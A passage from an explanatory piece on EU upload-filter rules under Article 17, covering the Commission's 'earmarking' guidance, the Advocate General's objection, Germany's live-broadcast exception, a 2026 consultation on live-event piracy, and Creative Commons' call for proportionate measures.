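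The European Commission used similar reasoning in its guidance of June 2021. It said that rights holders should be able to "earmark" works if unauthorised uploads could cause significant economic harm, and that platforms should take particular care with these works. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission said that the guidance was not legally binding and might need revising after the Polish case.

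Saugmandsgaard Øe objected to earmarking if it meant that a rights holder could have ambiguous uploads blocked just by asserting a risk of harm. The rights holder could then set C_FN in the formula, and a high enough figure would justify blocking almost anything. The German law has a narrower exception. If a rights holder requests it, the usual presumptions don't apply to a film or broadcast, including live sport, until its first showing ends.

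The Commission's latest work on copyright also covers live events. The directive scheduled a review for no earlier than June 2026, and that September the Commission opened a consultation on possible future measures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a page on the piracy of time-sensitive content, but none of its headings mentions Article 17. The consultation closed on 3 November.

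Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licences, argues in *Key Issues* (2026) that measures against live piracy must be proportionate and protect lawful uses. Broadcasters want pirated football streams blocked quickly because the streams lose most of their value when the match ends. Uploaders also need mistaken blocks corrected quickly, because a parody of that day's news may have few viewers left by the time a platform restores it.
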